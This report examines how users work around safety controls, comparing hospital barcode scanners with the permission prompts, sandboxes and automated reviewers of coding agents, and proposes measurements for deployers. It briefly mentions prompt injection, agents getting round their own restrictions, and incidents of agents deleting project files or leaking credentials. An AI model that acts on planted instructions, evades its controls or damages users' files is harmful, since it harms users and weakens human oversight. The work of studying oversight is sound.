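# User workarounds and the safety controls of deployed AI systems

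## What a workaround is and why capable people use one

People who use a system every day seldom use its safety controls exactly as the designers planned. In many hospitals, a nurse must scan the barcode on a patient's wristband before giving a drug, so that a computer can check the drug and dose against that patient's orders. Some nurses instead scan a copy they keep at the desk or on the drug trolley, because the wristband is smudged or the patient is asleep on it. Researchers who followed nurses on the wards have recorded this practice. A software developer can do something similar with an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages. The agent asks for permission before each command. After the fortieth harmless request, the developer changes a setting so that the agent runs commands without asking.

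A user of an AI system can be in the same position as a user of the hospital scanner, even though the scanner contains no AI. In both cases, the designers built a check that works only if a busy user performs it, and the user has found a way to do the job without it.

A safety control is any check meant to stop or catch a harmful action. A frontline user is someone who works with the system day to day, such as a nurse, pilot, plant operator, soldier or developer. A workaround is an informal practice that lets users get work done in a way the control's designers did not intend.

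### The controls on an AI agent, and who sets them

Coding agents have the most elaborate controls of any AI product in wide use. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both work on the developer's own computer, where they read and edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The lab that built the agent, the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) and the user all help decide what it may do.

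A permission prompt is a request that the user allow or deny one action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt in Claude Code shows the command with a short description and offers up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic review; and no. The second answer creates an allow-rule, a standing setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. For a shell command, the rule applies in every later session on that project, so one keystroke to get past an interruption can allow similar commands for months. Users can also write rules that always force a prompt or always refuse. The software applies refusals first, then forced prompts, then allow-rules, and an allow-rule cannot override a refusal.

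Such rules match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a refusal blocks the form of the command the agent usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program itself. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and networks a command can reach, however the agent words it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. By default, Codex on a developer's machine has no network access and can write only inside the project folder, and it asks before going beyond either limit.

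An automated reviewer is a second AI model that judges actions in the user's place. Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode and has made it the default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Among other things, the reviewer blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, deploying software to live systems, and merging a code change that no human has approved. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The reviewer in Codex has a narrower scope and judges only the actions that would otherwise have gone to the user.

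Alerts leave the decision with the person. For example, when Claude Code's reviewer flags the work of a subagent (a helper that the main agent has started), Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. When a second approval is required, no one person can decide alone, as when a colleague must approve a code change before it enters the main version of a program.

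| Control | Who sets it on a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The lab chooses which actions trigger one; deployer and user can add or remove triggers |
| Allow-rule | The user, often from the prompt itself; the deployer can make its own rules the only ones that count |
| Sandbox | The lab sets the default; the user can widen it unless the deployer has fixed it |
| Automated reviewer | The lab writes the standard policy; deployer and user can adapt it, and the deployer's text wins |
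| Alert | Mostly the lab |
| Required second approval | The deployer, usually on the server that holds the code |

Users override a control when they proceed despite an alert or without a check the system calls for. A hard stop is a control the user cannot override alone. An interlock is a device or program that prevents an action while a condition is unsafe, like the switch that keeps an industrial press from closing while its guard is open. A control's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions it stops. A false block occurs when a control stops a safe action. A nuisance alert is one that requires no action in the case at hand.

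The workarounds available to a user depend on who sets the control. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which return at the next launch. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a deployer can replace part of the automated reviewer's standard policy and an individual can supply local text, but the deployer's requirements take precedence. OpenAI (2026) lists a requirement for its own engineers that keeps Codex inside the sandbox, which rules out the full-access mode the company ships to customers.

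Other products give users less control over approvals. Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking even though its "Needs approval" setting was on, and the only way to prevent this was to block the tool altogether. Someone who tires of the prompts in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode has no setting to change, so the most likely workaround is to stop reading them, which leaves no trace in any configuration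 file.

### What counts as a workaround

The most careful definition of a workaround comes from hospital research. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviews 58 studies of hospital nurses, nearly all of them about controls without AI. It defines workarounds as behaviours that may differ from an organisation's prescribed or intended procedures, and that get round or temporarily fix a real or perceived hindrance in order to reach a goal or reach it more easily. Only 17 of the studies defined the term, which makes their counts hard to compare. The definition applies unchanged to AI agents because it depends on what people do and what they are trying to get done.

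A workaround differs from an error, sabotage and an attack by outsiders. An error is unintended, as when a nurse scans the wrong patient's wristband by mistake. Sabotage aims at harm, and Debono and colleagues left malicious violations out of their review for that reason. In an attack by outsiders, someone other than the user defeats the control. With AI agents, this is usually prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or file and the agent treats it as an instruction. A single incident can involve both a workaround and an attack, since bypassing a control can allow an attack that the control would have stopped. An agent that gets round its own restrictions is a separate problem, because no frontline user chose to bypass them.

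Authorised exceptions are not workarounds either. A plant engineer who disables an interlock for four hours under a signed permit, while a colleague watches the gauge instead, is using a managed bypass. This is an authorised, recorded and time-limited suspension of a control, with a substitute safeguard.

Whether a practice is a workaround therefore depends on what the designers intended, and with AI agents that changes from one software version to the next. By late 2026, "the agent runs without asking" could describe at least three situations. A developer in auto mode has kept the default, and a second model reviews the riskier commands. A developer with an allow-rule has exempted one family of commands from review. A developer in Claude Code's bypass mode has switched off nearly every prompt and check. Anthropic offers that mode only for isolated environments, such as a disposable container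 with no internet access, and states that it gives no protection against prompt injection. Bypass mode is a workaround on a laptop that holds the company's passwords, but not inside such a container, where the designers intended it to be used. Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone uses the mode and asks them to accept responsibility, then saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions.

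A workaround can customise, bypass or extend a control. Users customise a control when they adjust it to their work, like the developer who lets the test suite run without a prompt. They bypass a control when they avoid it, like the nurse who uses the copied barcode. They extend a control when they add a check that it lacks. For example, Claude Code lets users attach hooks, small programs of their own that run before the agent acts, and a developer might write one that blocks any edit to the billing files. Even when the designer provides the means, as Anthropic does with hooks, the user still decides what to check, and the designer can see from that check what the control lacked.

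These kinds of workaround mix in practice. Anthropic describes a setup in which the user allows all shell commands and adds a hook that rejects a chosen few. This replaces a broad check that people answer carelessly with a narrow one that applies the same way every time. Whether the result is safer depends on the catch rates of the two checks, which the settings file doesn't show.

Most people who use workarounds are competent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them senior, and surveyed 115 more. About a fifth of those who answered the permission questions said that they approve requests by default. One interviewee explained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others said that they read less closely when the agent works in a sandbox, which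 is sensible as long as the sandbox holds. These self-reports probably understate the carelessness. Among nurses, the motives are partly social. Debono and colleagues found that helping colleagues, fitting in with the ward and looking competent all encourage workarounds.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents for decades, thought that departing from instructions was a normal part of work. The person writing an instruction considers one task at a time, but the worker has several to manage at once, under constraints the writer didn't know about. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) observed that rules are in practice "never followed to the letter", even in nuclear power stations, and that civil servants can strike by following all their rules.

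### Four accounts of drift

Single workarounds add up to drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice away from the written procedure. Safety researchers have four well-known accounts of the gap between practice and procedure. None comes from work with AI, but the mechanism each proposes applies to AI agents to the extent that the people around them face the same pressures.

Rasmussen describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. People constantly make small changes to how they work. Management pushes them away from financial failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from heavy workload, so practice migrates toward accidents. Layers of defence can hide this migration, because when someone skips one check and others remain, nothing visible happens and nobody learns that the safety margin has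 shrunk. For example, a developer might stop reading approval prompts because there is a sandbox, while the team that runs the sandbox loosens it because developers read the prompts. Each decision would be reasonable if the other safeguard were still fully in place.

This account makes testable predictions. Drift should be fastest where pressure on cost and time is greatest. Users should use part of any new safety margin to work faster. A safety campaign should work only while people keep it up. Removing the act that set off an accident should do little, because another act would have set it off later. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, after people in ship design, harbour design, cargo handling and scheduling had each economised in their own area.

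The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified a different mechanism when she studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She initially believed that NASA's managers had broken safety rules, but as she recalls in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, the apparent violations were consistent with the agency's rules. The O-rings, rubber seals between the booster segments, had shown damage on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers worked out what had gone wrong after each flight and fixed it, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. The evening before the launch, engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

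In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan named the process in which a standard shifts and people keep complying with it the "normalisation of deviance". She has since summed up her finding as mistake rather than misconduct. The account predicts that a compliance audit will find little, that the files will contain the warning signs with an official explanation for each, and that newcomers will be alarmed by things insiders no longer notice. It also predicts that the problem will develop slowly. Vaughan points out that this gives an organisation more chances to step in, and that NASA missed those chances before both the Challenger disaster and the loss of Columbia in 2003.

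The weak step in NASA's reasoning was to infer that the shuttle was safe because earlier flights had returned safely. Twenty-four had done so before the Challenger disaster. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been one in ten on every flight, the chance of twenty-four safe returns in a row would have been 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8 per cent, so the record could not rule out a risk that high. Similarly, a developer who has approved two hundred commands unread, with no harm done, has evidence that accidents are not frequent, but very little about the risk of a rare and ruinous one.

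Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, described practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Planners write rules for situations in which every unit must coordinate with every other. Usually, though, each unit can work almost alone, so the rules seem more burdensome than the job requires, and units replace them with habits that suit their own tasks. When the units do depend on one another, each acts on the belief that the others still follow the original rules. Practical drift can happen without cost pressure or a technical anomaly for experts to explain away. The theory predicts that the danger lies in how groups interact, so an inspector who visits them one at a time will find sensible people and practices in each.

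The fourth account, from the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, contrasts work as imagined by designers and managers with work as done. It is hardly a theory of drift, because he thinks the two always differ, even when work goes well. No procedure foresees every condition, so people must fill in the rest. Their adjustments usually bring success, but the same adjustments sometimes bring failure. He therefore expects to find workarounds wherever work goes well, and expects strict enforcement of the procedure to reduce some of that success. The civil servants who strike by obeying their rules are evidence for his view.

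Vaughan, Hollnagel, Snook and Rasmussen disagree about how a deployer should interpret drift. Vaughan sees it as a loss of judgement that somebody should have stopped. Hollnagel sees it as the ordinary skill that keeps an imperfect system running, so a manager who suppresses it may get obedience but worse results. Snook falls between them, since each local habit he describes makes sense but the habits together lead to deaths. Rasmussen describes adaptation that brings work to the edge of an accident, yet he advises against fighting each deviation. He would make the edge visible and let people practise working near it, because working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a wide margin that erodes unnoticed.

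The disagreement comes partly from the choice of cases. Vaughan and Snook started from disasters and traced the drift backwards, which leaves out organisations where practice drifted just as far and nothing happened. Hollnagel starts from ordinary days, which contain few of the rare conditions that turn a habit into a catastrophe. Settling the matter for a given control would require measuring what happens to safety when users work around it, and such measurements are scarce. Debono and colleagues concluded that workarounds "can both subvert and augment patient safety", and found that few of the 58 studies they reviewed had measured the effect.

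## Finding out how a control is used in practice

Measuring how workarounds affect safety requires counting them first, and the count depends heavily on the method. A lab or deployer can use the system's own logs, direct observation of people at work, interviews and surveys, and public reports of incidents. All four leave out a good deal. The best evidence of how much they leave out comes from hospitals, where researchers have studied one control, the barcode check on drugs, both through its logs and by following nurses on their rounds.

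### Logs and observers on hospital wards

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of barcode scanning at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The scanners contained no AI. The researchers watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the scanners and read a month of override logs. They also used a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process and lists the ways each step could fail. Using all five methods, they identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, which ranged from smudged barcodes and failing batteries to emergencies.

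The logs came from four of the hospitals and covered 307,698 drug administrations in December 2005. Nurses overrode the system in 10.3 per cent of these, meaning that they recorded a drug as given without a confirming scan, either after an alert or because they did not or could not scan. They had to enter a reason each time, so the logs contained explanations as well as counts. Some reasons, such as a patient being too agitated to scan, were rare enough that an observer might wait a long time to see a case. The researchers used these entries to decide what to watch and ask about next.

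Workarounds that looked like normal use did not show up in the logs. A nurse who scans a copy of the patient's barcode stuck to a doorframe leaves the same entry as one who scans the patient's wristband. If a dose comes in four packets and the nurse scans one packet four times, the log shows a full and correct dose, even when one of the other packets holds a different drug. Koppel and colleagues listed their evidence for each of fifteen types of workaround. The logs supplied some of the evidence for two types: giving a drug without scanning the patient, and giving one without scanning the drug. For at least eleven of the other thirteen, none of the evidence came from the logs. For example, only observation showed that some nurses left the computer cart in the corridor because it didn't fit in the room, and so could not see its wrong-patient alarm.

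The logs also contained overrides that nobody would want to prevent. Sometimes the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg dose, and the scanner accepted only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. A nurse who overrode the system in that case was giving the patient the right amount.

Observers in the Netherlands found a much higher figure. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their drug rounds in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. In this method, called disguised observation, the nurses knew that a student was observing them but not exactly what the student was recording. After each round, the student compared the notes with the written procedures of the hospital or ward. The students recorded 5,793 administrations by 272 nurses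 and found at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent. Of the administrations with a workaround, 36 per cent involved a procedural one, such as not scanning at all, 28 per cent involved a problem with scanning the patient, such as a missing wristband, and 11 per cent involved a problem with scanning the drug, such as scanning for several patients at once.

The 10.3% and 62.7% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not the share of administrations in which logs miss a workaround. Koppel and colleagues counted overrides, whereas the Dutch students counted any departure from the local procedure, including drugs scanned too early, which would appear as ordinary entries in an American log. The hospitals were also in different countries, roughly a decade apart, and used different software. In addition, an override is not always a workaround. If a ward's procedure is to override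 when a label is torn, a nurse who does so adds to the American figure but would not have added to the Dutch one.

To find out how many workarounds a log misses, a researcher has to compare it with direct observation of the same shifts. If an observer notes 100 workarounds on a ward and the log has matching entries for 20 of them, the log misses four fifths. The researcher can then use that rate to correct the ward's other log figures, at least until the software or staffing changes.

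Observation is slow. Over the whole study, the Dutch students observed about 2 per cent as many administrations as the American logs recorded in a month. People may also behave better when watched, in which case the true Dutch rate was above 62.7 per cent. But an observer can record the conditions around each workaround. In the Dutch study, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse on the ward as with five or fewer (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). The odds were 3.6 times higher on evening rounds than on morning ones, and 2.6 times higher on Mondays than on Sundays. The nurse's experience made no significant difference.

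An odds ratio exaggerates the effect if it is read as a ratio of probabilities. If nurses on a lightly loaded ward worked around the scanner in 40 per cent of administrations, odds 5.6 times as high would mean 79 per cent, about double. The patient-to-nurse ratio is also an average for the whole ward during a shift, so a nurse on a busy ward may have had a light load. Average ratios at the four hospitals were 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each hospital had its own scanning software. The analysis allowed for differences between wards and between nurses but had no separate term for the hospital, so part of the apparent effect of workload may be due to clumsier software at the hospitals with higher ratios. Workload is still the first thing to record alongside a count of workarounds. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is probably the number of agents they supervise at once.

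### What an agent's logs record

A coding agent's logs can be far more detailed than a scanner's, because the lab's own software handles every action the agent takes. The fullest public figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic published them to argue for automated review over prompts, so it had a motive to choose numbers that make prompts look bad, but they come from real use. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). When Claude Code instead presented a plan of work for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

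If 97 per cent of requested commands are harmless and useful, a developer who reads every word will approve 97 per cent of them, so a high approval rate does not show that approvals were careless. The rise since March does not show that attention fell either, because the models, the users and the mix of commands that trigger prompts will all have changed in five months. The contrast with plans is better evidence, since people evidently do push back when Claude Code shows them something they can judge and care about. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and a request to run the test suite seldom involves such a preference. Only a request that deserves refusal shows whether anyone is reading, so Anthropic also planted dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

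The approval rate also leaves out every action that never reached a prompt. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users had at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written a shell allow-rule by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. The company doesn't say whether those are percentages of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or of the people who wrote rules, in which case about half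 did.

The approval rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week. Allow-rules cover 700 of them, 200 run in bypass mode, and the other 100 trigger a prompt. The developer approves 97 of those 100, so the approval rate is 97 per cent, but a person has the chance to stop only a tenth of all the actions.

The 25 per cent figure for bypass mode combines sessions in disposable containers with sessions on laptops that store passwords, and Anthropic does not say how many were of each kind. For a deployer, that split is the most important fact about the figure, and recording it takes one extra field in the log.

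Operators in industrial plants can also take automatic controls out of service, much as a developer turns off prompts. A control loop measures something like temperature or flow and moves a valve to hold it at a target. The loops described here contain no AI, and their main purpose is steady production rather than safety. In 2002, Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* reported on 26,000 controllers in refineries, paper mills and similar plants. It classed 36 per cent as "open loop", meaning that the controller was in manual mode, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30 per cent of the data.

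That is more than the share operators had switched off, because an output can stick at a limit without anyone choosing it, and some controllers are normally idle, such as those used only at start-up. In the same paper, Desborough and Miller report that operators had taken almost 30 per cent of controllers out of automatic control. Chemical Processing's *How Does Your Control System Measure Up?* also gives 30 per cent as typical. Many of the controllers in manual were obsolete or had an operating problem that kept them from working automatically.

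Desborough and Miller's figures for more elaborate controllers, which predict how the plant will respond and adjust many loops together, are more relevant to AI agents. As many as 30 per cent of these controllers were out of action. Operators had left a similar number running but set their limits so tightly that they could hardly change anything, and a status check would have listed these as switched on. A developer who leaves prompts on but allows every Python program has done much the same thing, so a lab that counts only which mode people use will overestimate how many of them still have a working check. Someone who reads only the settings file can make the opposite mistake, by counting an allow-rule that may not be in effect at the time. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the file, and applies them again when the user switches to another mode.

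Event logs also list related actions separately. Desborough and Miller describe an operator who retunes a controller on the night shift to get more output. The day shift, which wants to save energy and doesn't know about the change, gets a stream of alarms and puts the controller in manual. The log records each event, but an engineer who doesn't know what each shift was trying to do will see only an operator who turned off a control.

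### What experience changes

Logs can also show how habits change over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

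Anthropic's interpretation is that people still oversee the agent, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, and if it is right, automatic approval alone is a poor sign of neglect. But some of the increase in interruptions follows from automatic approval itself, since someone who answers every prompt can stop the agent by answering no and has less need to interrupt it.

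The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). A developer who is paying enough attention to correct the agent's choice of database might still not notice a command that uploads the customer list.

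The figures on experience also have a selection problem, because they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Before concluding that experience makes people loosen their controls, an analyst should check how the same people behaved in their first 50 sessions.

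The lab's logs can miss safeguards as well as workarounds. Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and found signs of at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, for 80 per cent of those actions. But a customer that deploys an agent may also have a person check its output in another system, where the customer can see the check and Anthropic cannot. This is one reason neither the lab nor the deployer can produce a full count alone.

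### What developers report

A log shows that a developer clicked "yes" but not whether they had read the command. Researchers can ask developers, but the answers depend a good deal on the question. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, and about a third said they skim them. Yet 70.1 per cent of the same group said they pay close attention to permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests.

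The interviews produced less confident answers than the survey. Almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding of the agent's behaviour as partial or absent, while 73 per cent of survey respondents claimed full understanding. The interviews and the survey differed in both participants and format, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods. Still, ticking "full understanding" on a form is easier than maintaining that claim through half an hour of questions.

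Interviews can also correct misreadings of the logs. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A product that learns from past clicks could therefore turn a tired user's approvals into a permanent allow-rule.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers about particular kinds of action, which is more useful than asking how careful they are in general. Of 203 developers, 64 per cent said that they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. This is compatible with the finding that only a fifth of Salerno's respondents approve by default, because a developer who reads every deletion request but approves every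 web request without close review would count towards the 64 per cent but does not approve by default.

Wu and colleagues also found that developers' care in reviewing code did not carry over to approving an agent's actions. Among developers who said that they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. A deployer who finds that code reviews are thorough has therefore learned little about how the same people treat permission prompts. Developers who gave agents more freedom also did not compensate by using more safeguards.

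Their results on risk awareness are harder to explain. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, against 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. Perhaps people who approve requests without close review are more likely to have had an incident themselves, but a survey at one point in time can't show which causes which. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action, so a deployer in such a field should not assume that its staff are careful.

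All these answers come from people who chose to take part, and recruiting them online has become difficult. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They discarded 251 because the respondent had finished implausibly fast, and in five submissions the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. Few of the remaining respondents could have checked their answers against a record, because only 20 per cent said they log or audit what their agents do.

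Neither team watched developers at work, so there is still no equivalent of the Dutch study for coding agents. Such a study would not be hard to do. With the developer's consent, an observer could sit beside them or record the screen, note which requests the developer opened and read, and match each one to its log entry.

### What public reports of damage add

Users also describe failures in public. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is slang for running an agent with all approvals off.) They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The user's review of actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic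 approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports involved both.

Such reports can connect a workaround to the damage that followed, which a usage log seldom does. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 per cent of the project. A settings log would have recorded only the changed preference, and a survey taken before the loss might have recorded that the user was satisfied.

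However, people can report only the harm they notice. Among the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user was aware of the harm, the user found out only later in 10 per cent and remained unaware in 8 per cent. Security researchers reported the latter cases, which typically involved stolen credentials, so unnoticed leaks are probably more common than the collection suggests. The collection also favours people who file bug reports, since 205 of the 290 reports came from GitHub, where developers share code and log faults. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but those totals depend on how many people use each product and where they complain, as well as on how safe it is.

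Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 per cent, and 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The closeness of these percentages doesn't show that bypassing the prompts adds almost no risk, and comparing them would be a mistake much like the subtraction of the hospital figures. The reports span 13 products and two years, more than a quarter of them show no actual harm, and a session may last two minutes or all night. To compare the risks, a lab needs the number of incidents per thousand actions in each mode, for the same product over the same period. It can count the actions from its own logs, but no collection of public reports will contain that number.

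### A minimum set of measurements

A lab or deployer could answer most of these questions with eight records.

| Record | Details to keep with it |
|---|---|
| Every agent action | Which check it met: prompt, allow-rule, sandbox, automated reviewer or none |
| Every answer to a prompt | Kind of action, seconds before the answer, number of earlier prompts in the session |
| Settings in force | Mode, breadth of each allow-rule, whether the agent runs in a container or near live passwords |
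| Refusals and interruptions | The user's reason, and what the agent did next |
| Checks that users or deployers have added | Hooks, later reviews and other safeguards outside the product |
| Workload | Agents running at once per user, time of day |
| Harm and near misses | Settings at the time, and the total number of actions in each mode |
| A sample of observed sessions | Each workaround, matched to its log entry or marked as leaving none |

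The record of every action matters most, because all the other rates depend on it. It is also easy to keep, since the lab can store categories and counts without the commands themselves. Response times are useful only for identifying approvals given without reading. Someone who approves a ten-line script in half a second has not read it, but someone who takes a minute may have been away from the screen. The deployer will have to supply the details about passwords, added checks and later reviews, because a lab often cannot see them.

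Labs are most likely to skip the observed sessions, which are the only way to find out what the other seven records miss. A small sample is enough to discover that a workaround exists, though far too small to measure a rare one precisely. If a practice occurs in one session in twenty, an observer who watches 60 random sessions has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A short interview on the same day about two or three particular requests will produce better answers than a general question about how carefully someone reads.

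Each record should also include the software version and the default settings that applied. On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, so many developers will have started to see fewer prompts without changing their habits. An analyst comparing July with September could mistake that drop for a change in behaviour if the records didn't note the new default.

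## Diagnosing why users go around a control

Suppose logs and a few observed sessions show that half a team approves shell commands without reading them. This habit could have several causes, which call for different responses. If approval prompts keep a job from running overnight, telling developers to read more carefully won't help. If developers can't tell what a command will do, showing them fewer commands won't help them judge the ones they still see.

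### Five causes and how to test for them

Koppel and colleagues found 31 types of cause for barcode workarounds, but most investigations need a shorter list: the control blocks a legitimate task, takes too much time, warns too often without reason, is hard to understand, or lacks something users need. For example, a barcode too smudged to scan blocks the task, and a prompt that shows a command but not its effect is hard to understand.

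An investigator should take one task at a time, because a developer may have a good reason to avoid the prompt in one task and none in another. For each task, the investigator can go through these steps:

1. Do the task with the control in place, together with someone who does it regularly. If they can't finish, the control blocks legitimate work.
2. Time the steps that the control adds, and multiply by how often they occur. A ten-second prompt costs 25 minutes a day for a developer who sees 150 of them.
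3. Draw a random sample of past alerts, and ask someone who knows the work how many called for any action.
4. Show the user a recent alert, and ask what it means and what would happen if they went ahead.
5. Look at what the user does instead. A substitute tool or a home-made check indicates what the control lacks.
6. Find out how many colleagues do the same thing in the same task, and where they learned it.

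The first step is to try the task with the control in place, because users will bypass a control that makes the job impossible, however clear or quick it is. There may be more than one cause, and causes can reinforce each other. For example, users find a ten-second prompt easier to tolerate when it is usually right.

Logs alone may not show why users go around a control, because different causes can leave identical entries. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia about non-AI alerts in patient record systems. Some doctors recognised an alert from its title or colour and dismissed it as irrelevant. Others didn't know how to respond, and one said that "no one told me how to". Doctors also complained about timing. For example, a reminder to update a patient's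 resuscitation plan appeared while they were opening the record for another purpose. A log would show a quick dismissal in all these cases. Some of the alerts that doctors dismissed quickly had been useful because they prompted a moment's thought, so a fast override doesn't prove that an alert failed.

### The arithmetic of nuisance alerts

A control can catch most dangerous cases and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1 per cent) are dangerous, and flags 80 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It then raises 80 correct alerts and 990 false alarms, so only about 7.5 per cent of its alerts are correct. A user who dismisses every alert will be right more than nine times in ten, but will also let through all 80 dangerous cases the control caught.

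The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are dangerous, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of safe cases that the control flags. With c at 80 per cent and f at 10 per cent throughout, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Dangerous cases in 10,000 | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
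|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

A developer who tests the control on examples, half of them dangerous, will therefore see 89 per cent of its alerts confirmed, while users who meet danger in 1 per cent of cases will see only 7.5 per cent confirmed. Both are right about the control. Two groups of users can disagree for the same reason. An alert that makes sense in intensive care, where many patients are deteriorating, may produce mostly false alarms on a ward where few are.

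The base rate also changes as an AI agent improves. If a new model proposes dangerous actions a tenth as often, and the control flags safe and dangerous actions at the same rates as before, the share of alerts that are real falls from 7.5 to 0.8 per cent, or from about one in 13 to one in 126. Users may well start ignoring alerts when the agent has become safer, and an investigator who looks only at their behaviour could conclude that they have become less disciplined.

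Catching more dangers does little to reduce the nuisance of false alarms. If 1 per cent of cases were dangerous and the control caught them all, 9.2 per cent of alerts would be real. Halving the false alarms while still catching 80 per cent of dangers would make 13.9 per cent of alerts real. For half the alerts to be real at that catch rate, the control could flag only about 0.8 per cent of safe cases.

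A permission prompt before every shell command is the extreme case. It flags safe and dangerous commands alike, so the share of prompts the user should refuse equals the base rate of dangerous commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, 999 of every thousand prompts are for harmless commands.

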